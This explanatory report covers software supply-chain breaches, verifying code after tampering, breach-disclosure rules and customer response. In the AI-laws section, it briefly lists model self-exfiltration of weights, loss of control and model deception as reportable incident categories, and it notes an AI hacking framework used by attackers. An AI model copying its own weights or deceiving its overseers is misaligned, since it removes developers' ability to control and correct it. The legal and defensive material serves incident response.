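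Nobody has reported that altered code reached customers. It is unclear whether the attackers got into SAP's private code, since the company publishes many open-source projects on GitHub (Infobae, *SAP detectó un ataque donde hackers habrían copiado y alterado su código*, 2026). SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told Die Zeit that the company spotted the activity at once, but SAP has not said when it began.

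As of 4 December, SAP had not confirmed the token theft or the code changes, or said which repositories were affected (Rojas, 2026, *SAP confirms security incident after reports hackers stole employee tokens to alter*). Nobody has publicly named the attackers, so there is no basis for calling the breach state-linked.

### Stopping the builds and checking the history

A vendor that suspects tampering should first stop all builds and releases, so that it doesn't ship altered code. It should copy the build machines' disks before cleaning them. CrowdStrike worked out how the SolarWinds intruders had altered Orion by analysing a build server, and wiping that server would have destroyed the evidence. If customers urgently need a fix meanwhile, engineers can build it on a new machine that has never been connected to the old ones.

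The vendor then compares the repository's history with copies that the intruders couldn't reach, such as offline backups. Git calculates an identifier for each saved version from that version's contents and the identifier of the version before it. If someone changes an old version, every later identifier changes too. If the identifier of the newest version in a trusted backup also appears in the current history, everything up to that version is almost certainly unchanged, and the vendor has to review only what came later.

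This kind of comparison foiled an attempt to put a backdoor in Linux in 2003. Someone had added two lines to a public copy of the code, and the developers noticed because the lines were missing from the main repository. The backdoor would have given a user full control of the machine, and it looked like a common typing mistake, with one equals sign instead of two.

The backup has to be older than the intrusion. In January 2021, SolarWinds would have considered a backup from August 2019 safe, but by May it knew that the intruders had broken in before the backup was made.

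### Reviewing the changes

Engineers next review every change that came from an account the intruder may have used. To find these changes, they need the server's record of which account uploaded each one, because Git lets people enter any name as the author. They should also check who approved each change, since an intruder with two accounts can approve their own work. Build scripts and the list of outside components need the same scrutiny as the product's code, because a one-line change there can bring in a malicious program.

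If the intruder had access to 12 accounts for ten months, and each account made 40 changes a month, engineers would have 4,800 changes to review. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,200 hours, or 150 working days. Checking a random tenth would take only 15 days, but if there were a single malicious change, there would be a 90% chance that the sample left it out.

Reviewers could read a malicious change and miss it, because a skilled intruder would make it look like an honest mistake, such as a missing permission check. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of recognising it, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two working independently will. The vendor should start with changes to login code, encryption code and any code that handles messages from untrusted sources. It should undo any change it can't explain, even one that looks harmless.

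### Rebuilding and comparing

Once the source looks clean, the vendor rebuilds the product on new machines and compares the result with what it shipped. It needs to install the operating system and build tools from trusted copies, and to keep the machines out of the company's normal account system. In the BO Team case, the intruders controlled the central account directory, so any machine that relied on it would have been unsafe.

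The vendor should get the shipped files from customers or old installation discs, because an intruder may have restored the original files on the vendor's own server. The vendor also has to remove the signatures before comparing the files, since it adds them after the build.

If the files match, the build system didn't add anything. The table shows how this compares with the other checks.

| Where the code got in | Would checking the signature reveal it? | Would reviewing the source reveal it? | Would comparing with a clean rebuild reveal it? |
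|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | No | Yes, if the reviewer recognises it | No, because the rebuild contains it too |
| Outside component | No | Only if the vendor also reviews the component | No, if the rebuild uses the same component |
| Build system | No | No | Yes |
| Signing step | No | No | Yes, if the vendor can get hold of the file |
| Update server | Yes, unless the intruder can use the vendor's key | No | Yes, if the vendor can get hold of the file |

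Comparing files is hard because two unaltered builds of the same code often differ. Build tools may write the time, the name of a folder or a random number into the product, or process files in a different order. An engineer who finds thousands of such differences can easily overlook one caused by tampering.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets the same file, bit for bit. To achieve this, developers set the recorded time to a fixed value, sort files before processing them, and list the exact version of every tool. The volunteers who make Debian, a free operating system, have worked on this since 2013.

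Any difference between two such builds then needs an explanation. Outsiders can do the comparison themselves for open-source software, but customers of closed software lack the source and have to trust the vendor or an auditor it has hired.

After its breach, SolarWinds started building its software in three separate environments, each with its own logins, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three. How much this helps depends on what the environments share. If an intruder has a probability *p* of taking over each environment separately, and a probability *s* of taking over something that controls all of them, then the chance of losing all *n* environments is

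*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*^*n*.

Suppose *p* is 5%. If the three environments share nothing, the chance of losing all of them is about 0.01%. If there is also a 2% chance that the intruder takes over a shared account system, it rises to about 2%. Adding a fourth environment would hardly change that, so the vendor should separate the accounts instead. (These percentages are invented.)

Reproducible builds don't reveal malicious code that is already in the source or in an outside component, because every environment builds it in.

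### Records of how the product was built

A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file was produced, including the source version, the build machine and the tools. If a vendor later learns that a machine or component was compromised, it can use these records to look up which products are affected.

SLSA, a framework that Google proposed in 2021, grades how hard these records are to fake. Build level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a dedicated build service to create and sign it. Level 3 also requires that service to keep builds separate from one another and store its signing key where builds can't access it, so someone who hijacks a developer's account can't easily forge a record.

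Another system, in-toto, began at New York University and covers the whole process. The vendor signs a plan that lists each step and who may carry it out. The person or machine that carries out a step signs a list of fingerprints of the files that went in and came out. A program then checks that each step used exactly what the previous one produced. This check would reveal a file swapped between the build server and the signing server.

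Either kind of record could have missed the tampering at SolarWinds. If the build server had taken fingerprints of the source files just before compiling and of the finished product just after, the record would have linked the genuine source to a product with a backdoor, because the malicious source file was in place only between those two steps. The signature on the record would still have been valid. Since a provenance record depends on the machine that makes it, vendors can reduce the risk by requiring two independent machines to produce the same result, which works only if the build is reproducible.

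### Replacing keys and releasing again

The vendor should stop using its old signing key as soon as it suspects tampering, and should create the new one only on equipment the intruders have never reached. Otherwise the intruders may get the new key too.

Customers' machines recognise a vendor's key by its certificate, a document in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. The authority can revoke the certificate so that machines stop trusting it. GitHub did this after someone used a stolen token to copy some of its repositories in December 2022. The thief got encrypted signing certificates for two GitHub programs, but apparently not the passwords, according to Naked Security's *GitHub code-signing certificates stolen (but will be revoked this week)* (2023). If the thief had guessed the passwords, they could have signed almost any program in GitHub's name, so revoking the certificates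 was much safer than leaving them valid.

Revocation can also disrupt customers. SolarWinds had used the same certificate for Orion and for many products with no known tampering, so it had to rebuild, re-sign and re-release them all. SolarWinds (2021) warned that after the revocation on 8 March 2021, customers would be unable to install the old versions, and some installed copies might stop working. The revocation came 86 days after SolarWinds learned of the attack, and N-able's *Digital Certificate Update for MSP Products* (2020) shows that the company had obtained an extension.

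That delay gave customers time to update, but it left the certificate on the malicious versions valid for almost three months. A vendor that uses a separate key for each product can revoke one much sooner, because fewer customers have to update.

Each new release should have a new version number so that customers can tell whether they have it. The vendor should also publish the file's fingerprint on a site that doesn't depend on the update server. A Notepad++ user who compared the malicious installer's fingerprint with one published on another site would have seen a mismatch.

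### Keys held in hardware

A hardware security module is a device that creates a key and signs files with it but never releases the key. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for certificate authorities, has required hardware protection for the keys behind publicly trusted code-signing certificates since June 2023.

An intruder can't copy a signing key held in a hardware device and use it elsewhere, the way Chinese hackers did with a Microsoft login-signing key in 2023, but may still get the device to sign a malicious file. SolarWinds signed the altered product itself, so keeping the key in hardware would have made no difference.

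The signing device is more useful if it keeps a log and signs a release only after two people approve it. The vendor can compare the log with its list of releases. If the device has signed 212 files and the vendor released only 211, someone has to account for the extra one. The two people approving a release should also wait until independent builds match, or they will approve whatever the build server produces.

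### Compromised compilers

Even a rebuild on a clean machine depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the danger of this dependence in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this change. To hide it, the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes whenever someone uses it to compile a new compiler. After compiling this version once, the attacker restores the original source. The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one still adds the secret password to the login program.

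Reading source code can't reveal this attack. Reproducible builds can't either if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because every build will produce the same compromised file.

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a detailed reply in 2005 and expanded it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an unrelated source:

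1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The resulting program should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine code will look different.
2. Use that program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compile the same source code with the suspect compiler, and compare the result with the one from step 2.

The compilers used in steps 2 and 3 should behave identically, so they should produce identical files. If the suspect compiler secretly adds code, the files will differ. Wheeler showed that the method works on GCC, a widely used compiler.

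The unrelated compiler only has to be free of hidden code that affects this test. An attacker would have to plant matching backdoors in both compilers, and the vendor can make that harder by choosing an old or obscure compiler for the test. But the method shows only that the tested compiler matches its source code, so someone still has to read that source for malicious code. The method also requires a compiler that produces the same output every time.

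Thompson's attack shouldn't be most vendors' first concern, although it is possible. The SolarWinds intruders got a backdoor into a signed product without tampering with the compiler, by changing one of the files it read. Before checking its compiler, a vendor should make its builds reproducible and compare them across separate machines. That would catch an attack like the one on SolarWinds, and the vendor needs reproducible builds for Wheeler's test anyway.

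## Telling regulators, customers and the public

A breached vendor usually has to disclose the breach before it finishes investigating. Investors want to know whether the breach will cost the company money, governments want to warn other likely victims, and customers need to know what to do about their own systems. Healey argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the purposes they serve. The main US rule exists to inform investors, so a company can comply with it while telling customers very little they can use.

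### The deadlines

The table gives the main deadlines as of early December 2026. The US critical-infrastructure rule, known as CIRCIA, is not yet in force.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | The company decides that the breach is material | 4 business days, unless the Attorney General allows a delay | The public |
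| CIRCIA, as proposed | The company reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA |
| CIRCIA, ransom payments | The company pays | 24 hours | CISA |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, flaw under attack | The manufacturer becomes aware of the attacks | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
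| EU Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | The manufacturer becomes aware of the incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of the fuller notice | The same |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, notice to users | The manufacturer becomes aware of either event | No fixed number of hours | Affected users and, where appropriate, all users |

Other duties can apply at the same time. For example, US defence contractors with security clearance have 72 hours to report to the Department of War, and a company that loses Europeans' personal data generally has 72 hours to tell a data-protection authority.

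### The US securities rule

Companies listed in the United States use Form 8-K to tell investors about major events. Item 1.05 of the form covers "material" breaches, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company must report such a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material, rather than of discovering it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" but sets no limit in days.

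The company has to describe the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of the breach. It can leave out technical details, such as unfixed flaws, if publishing them would hinder its response.

The US Attorney General can postpone the disclosure by up to 30 days, then by up to 30 more, and in extraordinary circumstances by a further 60. After those 120 days, only the SEC can allow more time. In its guidelines, the Department of Justice (2023) explained that it asks whether the announcement would endanger national security or public safety, not whether the breach itself does. It expected companies to ask for a delay mainly in these situations:

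- The intruders probably used a technique that nobody knows how to block yet, and the announcement could lead to more attacks.
- The breached system holds sensitive government information, and the announcement would make it easier to attack.
- The announcement would undermine repairs to a critical system.

Government agencies can also recommend a delay, for instance to protect a confidential source or a planned operation against the hackers. The Attorney General has to act within four business days after the company determines that the breach is material. The Justice Department therefore advises companies to contact the FBI well before they make that determination.

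Foreign companies listed in the United States, such as SAP, have a similar duty under Form 6-K (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). SIFMA, which represents securities firms, and four other financial trade associations wrote to the SEC on 10 April 2026. They asked it to rescind Item 1.05, or else to narrow it substantially and give companies legal protection for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity, according to Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026).

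The SEC seems to be reviewing its general disclosure rules line by line, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), so Item 1.05 could still change. But Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, a guide to preparing for CIRCIA, lists its four-day reporting duty among those still in effect.

### The US critical-infrastructure rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

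Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that its proposed reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology. "Substantial" incidents would include those that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality. Theft of source code is a loss of confidentiality, so a theft as large as the theft from F5 would very likely count, but the theft of a single minor repository might not.

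The final rule may differ in what it covers. CISA held more public meetings on the proposal in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats them as a sign of possible changes. Many commenters had asked for clearer definitions and less paperwork.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the requirement covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports.

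To classify a flaw as "actively exploited", the manufacturer needs reliable evidence that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. The theft of a report describing an unfixed flaw isn't enough. A theft of source code is more likely to be reportable as a severe incident. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), an incident is severe if it harms, or "is capable of negatively affecting", the product's ability to protect important data or functions. It is also severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or on a user's network.

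This test is broad enough that an intrusion would meet it if the intruder was able to change the code, even if they changed nothing. If the intruder could only read the code, the answer probably depends on what was in it. Working keys or reports of unfixed flaws could easily lead to attacks on the product, whereas a copy of old code without secrets may not meet the test. A manufacturer in doubt would do better to report, since an unnecessary report takes only a few hours.

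The reporting period starts once the manufacturer is reasonably certain that a reportable event has happened. It can make an initial assessment first, but must do so as soon as possible. Manufacturers also have to tell affected users (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, 2026). Of the rules in the table, only this one requires a vendor to tell its customers directly.

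Manufacturers file their reports on a platform run by ENISA. They choose which national response team receives the report first, usually the one in the country of their main EU establishment, and that team passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a person has to type each notification into a web form, and that a report sent to the wrong country may be invalid. A vendor should work out which country to report to, and register its staff, before a breach.

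A database of flaws that attackers are exploiting would be valuable to a spy. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the team that first receives a report can withhold information from the other teams in exceptional circumstances. This protects the report but leaves other countries uninformed for longer.

Enforcement is weak for now. ComplexDiscovery pointed out that the article on penalties isn't among the provisions that took effect early, so on a plain reading the law's fines apply only from 11 December 2027.

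### F5's 67 days

F5 discovered its breach on 9 August 2025 and announced it 67 days later, on 15 October. The Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September, 34 days after the discovery.

F5 has not said when it decided that the breach was material, but the dates narrow it down. The first delay can last at most 30 days beyond the original deadline. If F5 had only one such delay and filed on time, its original deadline was 15 September or later, so it made the decision on 9 September or later. The table shows how the 67 days divide if it decided on 9 September.

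| Period in 2025 | Days | What F5 was allowed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August to 9 September | 31 | Decide whether the breach was material, without unreasonable delay |
| 9 to 15 September | 6 | Prepare the filing (4 business days and a weekend) |
| 15 September to 15 October | 30 | Wait, with the Justice Department's permission |

Even if F5 had a second delay that it didn't mention, it could hardly have made its decision before 8 September, because the Attorney General has to act within four business days of that decision. The wait before the decision, which the rule controls least, was therefore about as long as the delay the government approved.

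F5 may well have needed a month to find out what the intruders had taken. Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors, has asked whether the company reached its decision early enough that it should have disclosed the intrusion sooner. The firm was looking for clients, so its question is not evidence that F5 broke the rule. On 19 December 2025, investors sued F5 over its disclosures, according to the *Case Summary* from DiCello Levitt, another firm that represents investors.

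The European law would have required much faster reporting. If it had applied in August 2025, and F5 had been reasonably certain of a severe incident on the day it found the intruders, F5 would have had to send an early warning by 10 August, a fuller notice by 12 August and a final report by about 12 September. F5 said it was working with the US government, but under this law authorities across Europe would also have learned of the incident. Customers might still have waited, because the law sets no fixed deadline for telling them.

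### For and against waiting

The strongest reason to delay an announcement is to prepare fixes. The intruders had stolen reports of unfixed flaws in BIG-IP. If F5 had announced this in August, other attackers would have known to look for serious flaws, and customers would have had no update to install. F5 instead released the updates with the announcement and counted 24,000 downloads in the first week.

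A vendor may also want to watch the intruders, or help the police do so, without alerting them. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* attributes F5's permission to delay disclosure to "ongoing law enforcement considerations". F5 gave customers no specific reason for not disclosing the breach sooner, writing that it had tried to be "timely, responsible, accurate, and actionable" and had worked closely with law enforcement.

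One argument against waiting is that the thieves already had the reports, so secrecy kept the information from customers and other attackers but not from the people most likely to use it. Another is that customers could have protected themselves before there was a fix. F5 advises them never to expose the management interface, the page from which administrators control a device, to the public internet. If the theft had been disclosed in August, those who had neglected this advice would have had a good reason to follow it, and customers could also have stopped deleting their logs.

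A general warning might have avoided most of the harm on both sides. F5 could have announced in August that intruders had been in its development systems, without mentioning the stolen bug reports, and asked customers to save their logs and close off their management interfaces. The Justice Department says in its own guidelines that companies can typically describe a breach in general terms without endangering anyone. The warning would have shown the intruders that F5 had found them, but they may well have noticed already, because F5 had started shutting them out on 9 August.

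A few weeks of silence about the flaws therefore seems justified, but silence about the whole breach is harder to defend. The police may have had a good reason that they couldn't make public. Without one, a vendor should publish a short warning once it has contained the intruders, and the details when the fixes are ready.

### Notices that misled

On 22 October 2024, the SEC fined four companies that the SolarWinds intruders had breached. It found that each had misled investors about what happened:

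- Unisys, an IT services company, paid $4 million. It had described breaches as a hypothetical risk although it knew that it had suffered two.
- Avaya, which makes business phone systems, paid $1 million. It had disclosed that the intruders read a limited number of emails, but not that they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage.
- Check Point, a security company, paid $995,000. It had described its risks in generic terms.
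- Mimecast, which filters companies' email, paid $990,000.

None of the four admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

Mimecast's case is the most relevant to stolen code. In March 2021 it disclosed that the intruders had downloaded a limited number of its source-code repositories, but said the code was incomplete and "insufficient to build and run any aspect of the Mimecast service". According to the SEC's order, the intruders had taken 50% of the code that logged Mimecast's service in to Microsoft 365, 76% of the code that let the two services work together, and 58% of the code in a third area. The SEC also faulted Mimecast for not disclosing that the intruders had accessed encrypted credentials belonging to about 31,000 customers.

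Mimecast's statement that the stolen code was not enough to build and run its service may have been true, but it reassured readers about something that mattered little, because someone looking for a mistake in the login code doesn't need to build or run the whole service. "Limited number" was also a poor description because a few repositories can hold most of the important code. Mimecast could have avoided both problems by naming the functions and giving the percentages.

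Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the orders. They argued that the SEC was judging companies in hindsight and punishing them for leaving out details that investors didn't need. They have a point about investors, few of whom could have done much with the percentages. But the percentages would have been very useful to customers, which is a good reason not to rely on a securities regulator to make sure notices tell customers what they need.

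The SEC had less success in court against SolarWinds itself. In October 2023 it sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors before and after the attack. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds' first notice, filed two days after it learned of the backdoor, described what an attacker could do with the backdoor but left out earlier customer reports that pointed to actual attacks. In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about that notice, which he found relied on "hindsight and speculation". He let the SEC continue with its claims that a statement on SolarWinds' website, posted before the attack was discovered, overstated the company's security.

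The SEC dropped what remained of the case on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring it again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent, so the dismissal doesn't clear SolarWinds of that accusation. The judge's ruling suggests that courts will forgive gaps in a notice a company writes in the first two days. Mimecast had less excuse, because it published its description in March, about two months after it learned of its breach.

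### A mistake that Microsoft left uncorrected

In 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The US State Department noticed the intrusion in June and alerted Microsoft.

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the group had probably obtained the key. A computer had crashed in 2021, and the automatic record of the crash had accidentally included the key. Microsoft had moved that record to a less protected part of its network, where the intruders could have found it through an engineer's hijacked account.

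The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents, reported on the case in spring 2024. It found that Microsoft had no evidence of a crash record containing the key. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its published explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the explanation on 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it, and only after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would.

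The difference mattered to customers because if the key had leaked through a crash, Microsoft could prevent a repeat by removing keys from crash records, but if nobody knew how the thieves got it, they might have taken other keys the same way. The board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how the key was stolen, and it cited the late correction as one reason for calling the company's security culture inadequate.

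Publishing a theory early was reasonable, and Microsoft had said it lacked logs to prove this one. Its worse mistake was leaving the theory up after its own investigators had stopped believing it. A vendor should date each version of its account, correct it within days of learning it is wrong, and say at the top what has changed. It should also send the correction to everyone who received the original, because few readers will go back to a page they read six months ago.

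### What AI laws require after a theft

AI developers have extra reporting duties, but most concern model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The table shows when a theft must be reported.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Is a theft of source code alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days after discovery | No |
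| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same, after amendments | 72 hours | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A "serious cybersecurity breach", including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | 5 days for a first report | Possibly |

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this part of the law. The other kinds of critical safety incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model,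 so the theft of source code does not count as one. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their plans for protecting unreleased weights, and forbids materially misleading statements about whether they follow those plans. A developer that kept describing its protections as effective after a theft might break this rule even if it had no duty to report the theft.

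**New York.** The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights" if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original wording would have given the government more warning of a theft because it applied even if nobody had been hurt. Neither version covers source code.

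**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death and disruption of critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention stolen weights. The code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply, fills this gap. Signatories promise a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and they count the theft of weights as one even if nobody has been hurt. ("Self-exfiltration" means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control.)

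The code gives stolen weights only as an example, so a serious theft of training code could also qualify. A signatory could argue that the breach involved its source code, not its model, but this argument would be weak if the stolen repository also held keys to the servers where the weights were stored.

An AI developer might have to report stolen code under the general rules even when the AI laws don't apply. If its shares trade in the United States, it has to decide whether the theft is material, and investors would very likely care about the loss of a valuable training method. If it sells software that runs on customers' machines in Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act may apply too. A privately held developer that offers its models only through a website might not be covered by either rule. The US public might then never learn that the developer's source code was stolen. CIRCIA alone wouldn't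 change that, because companies would report to CISA and not to the public.

### What a useful notice contains

Customers reading a breach notice need to decide what to do that day and how worried to be afterwards. To help them act, the vendor should name the affected products, the versions to install, the settings to change and the signs of intrusion to search for. To help them judge how worried to be, it should give dates, describe what the intruders took, and admit what it couldn't find out.

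A vendor could fit most of this into one paragraph. Here is an invented example:

*On 9 March we found an intruder in our development systems. Our logs begin on 9 December, and we cannot tell what happened before then. The intruder downloaded at least 35 of our 400 repositories, including the login code for our firewall, and could have read the rest. They also copied four reports of unfixed flaws. Version 8.2 fixes all four, so please install it today. We have cancelled every password and key in the stolen files. We have not yet checked whether our released products were altered, and will report on this by 30 March.*

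A customer can act on this notice without having to guess what "certain files" means.

The table shows grades, on the same points, for two of F5's notices. They are the text of the Form 8-K that F5 filed on 15 October 2025 and the answers to customers' questions that it published on 22 October.

| What the notice should contain | Form 8-K, 15 October | Answers to customers, 22 October |
|---|---|---|
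| Dates of entry, discovery and containment, and how far back the logs go | Partly. Gives the discovery date, but describes the intruders' stay only as "long-term" | No. Mentions "available logs" without giving their dates |
| What the intruders took, and how much | Partly. Names BIG-IP, but says only "certain portions" of its code | Partly. Describes the customer data, but gives no amounts |
| Whether they took secrets or reports of unfixed flaws | Partly. Discloses the reports, but not whether any secrets were taken | Partly. Confirms that the updates fix high-severity flaws in the stolen information, but doesn't mention secrets |
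| Who checked the product for tampering, and what they checked | Partly. Says that independent reviews supported its finding on the source code and build systems, but doesn't name the firms | Mostly. Names NCC Group and IOActive and says that their reviews supported the same finding, but not how much of the code they read |
| What customers should do | No | Yes. Lists four fixed versions and tells customers to protect management interfaces |
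| Signs of an intrusion to look for | No | Partly. Available on request, with a general guide to searching for the intruders |
| What is still unknown, and when the next update is due | Partly. Says the investigation continues, but sets no date | Partly. Says the review of customer files continues, but sets no date |

The Form 8-K's lack of instructions is less serious because F5 wrote it for investors and attached a separate notice for customers. Even for an investor, though, "long-term" is a poor substitute for a date or an estimate. F5's answers of 22 October are much more useful to people who run BIG-IP devices, although it could have published the list of fixed versions in the same format a week earlier.

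Some of the most practical advice came from a government agency, the NCSC. Its notice listed the affected hardware and software by name, including devices too old for F5 to support, and told customers to start by finding every F5 product they owned.

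## What customers of a breached vendor should do

A customer who has just read a vendor's notice usually can't tell whether the intruders have reached its own systems. Most of the work is the same either way, so it should start at once. A sensible order is:

1. Find every place where the product runs, including at suppliers that run it on the customer's behalf.
2. Take the product's management interfaces off the internet.
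3. Install the vendor's updates, after checking that the files are genuine.
4. Replace every password, key and certificate that the vendor or the product held.
5. Search for signs that someone has already got in.
6. Decide whether to keep the product.

The search depends on logs, so someone should stop their automatic deletion on the first day.

This order suits a theft of source code or bug reports, such as the one at F5, because the intruders still have to find a way into each customer's systems. If they already hold working credentials for those systems, the customer should cut off the vendor's access first.

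Early notices can understate a breach. The firewall maker SonicWall said on 17 September 2025 that a breach of its cloud backup service affected 5% of its firewalls. Three weeks later it said the intruders had accessed the backup files of every customer who used the service, according to Kaseya's *The week in breach news*. Customers should save their logs and close their management interfaces even if the vendor says they are unaffected.

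### The US directive on F5

CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-01 on 15 October 2025, the day F5 announced its breach. The directive applied only to US civilian federal agencies, but it is a good model for other organisations because it turned a vague notice into tasks with deadlines.

Agencies had to list their F5 products and check whether the management interfaces were reachable from the public internet. They had until 22 October to update the main BIG-IP products and until 31 October to update the rest. Before installing each update, they had to check the file's fingerprint against the one F5 had published. They also had to disconnect internet-facing devices that F5 no longer supported, unless a critical task depended on them. By 29 October they had to send CISA an inventory and an account of what they had done.

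Lockheed Martin's *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025), which the defence company published for its suppliers, lists a wide range of products in scope: two families of hardware, any F5 device past its end of support, and several software versions. The software versions are easy to miss because they run on general-purpose servers rather than F5 hardware. A customer may also depend on F5 devices that someone else owns. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), from the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, sets out how cloud providers should respond, but private customers have to ask their own providers.

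The directive dealt mainly with finding, closing and updating devices, so other organisations also need to replace credentials. A device like BIG-IP can hold administrators' passwords and the private keys of the websites behind it. Customers should normally replace these after the update, because an intruder still on the device could copy the new ones too. Updating doesn't remove an intruder, so customers also have to look for unfamiliar administrator accounts, changed system files and connections to unknown addresses.

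It is unclear how many agencies met the deadlines. In January 2026, CISA closed ten older emergency directives after finding that agencies had met their objectives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*, but the F5 directive was not among them. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed a deadline for securing their cloud services under another CISA order, and that CISA lacks the power to compel them. An organisation that copies the procedure should name someone to check that the work was done.

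### How ConnectWise's access became the intruders' access

ConnectWise sells most of its products to managed service providers, outside firms that run the technology of smaller companies. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly called SkyKick, copies those companies' email, files and chats from Microsoft 365 so that the data can be restored after an accident or attack.

To set up the application, an administrator at each company approves it once. Microsoft then creates an identity for it in the company's tenant, which is the company's separate area of Microsoft 365. From then on the application can read and write data without anyone logging in. This standing access lasts until someone removes it.

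The application authenticates with a credential that ConnectWise held, and the same credential worked in every tenant that had approved the application. Attackers had this credential in October 2026, and ConnectWise has not established how they got it. Requiring a second login factor did not stop them, because applications sign in without one.

Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) describes sign-ins found by Huntress, a company that monitors smaller businesses for intrusions. Between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October, someone signed in as the backup application to one tenant after another, a few seconds apart and in a fixed order, which looked like a script working through a list. The sign-ins came from a commercial hosting provider, whereas the real application normally connects from Microsoft's cloud.

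Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (21 October 2026) attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, the Chinese state-aligned group whose password guessing had failed days earlier. The group used ARTEX, the AI hacking framework, to speed up the work. Greig reports that Microsoft linked the two by matching network addresses from the attack with ones in its own investigations. ConnectWise accepted that a China-aligned group was responsible, partly because of Microsoft's evidence.

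### Attempted, successful and harmful access

Reports of the attack mix up attempted sign-ins, successful sign-ins, and sign-ins that led to changes in a customer's tenant. An attempt may fail, and only some of the successful sign-ins are known to have led to changes.

| What happened | How many tenants | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers tried to sign in | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Sign-in activity from the attackers' address | Almost 1,000 | Huntress |
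| Confirmed unauthorised sign-ins, by 16 October | 162 | Huntress |
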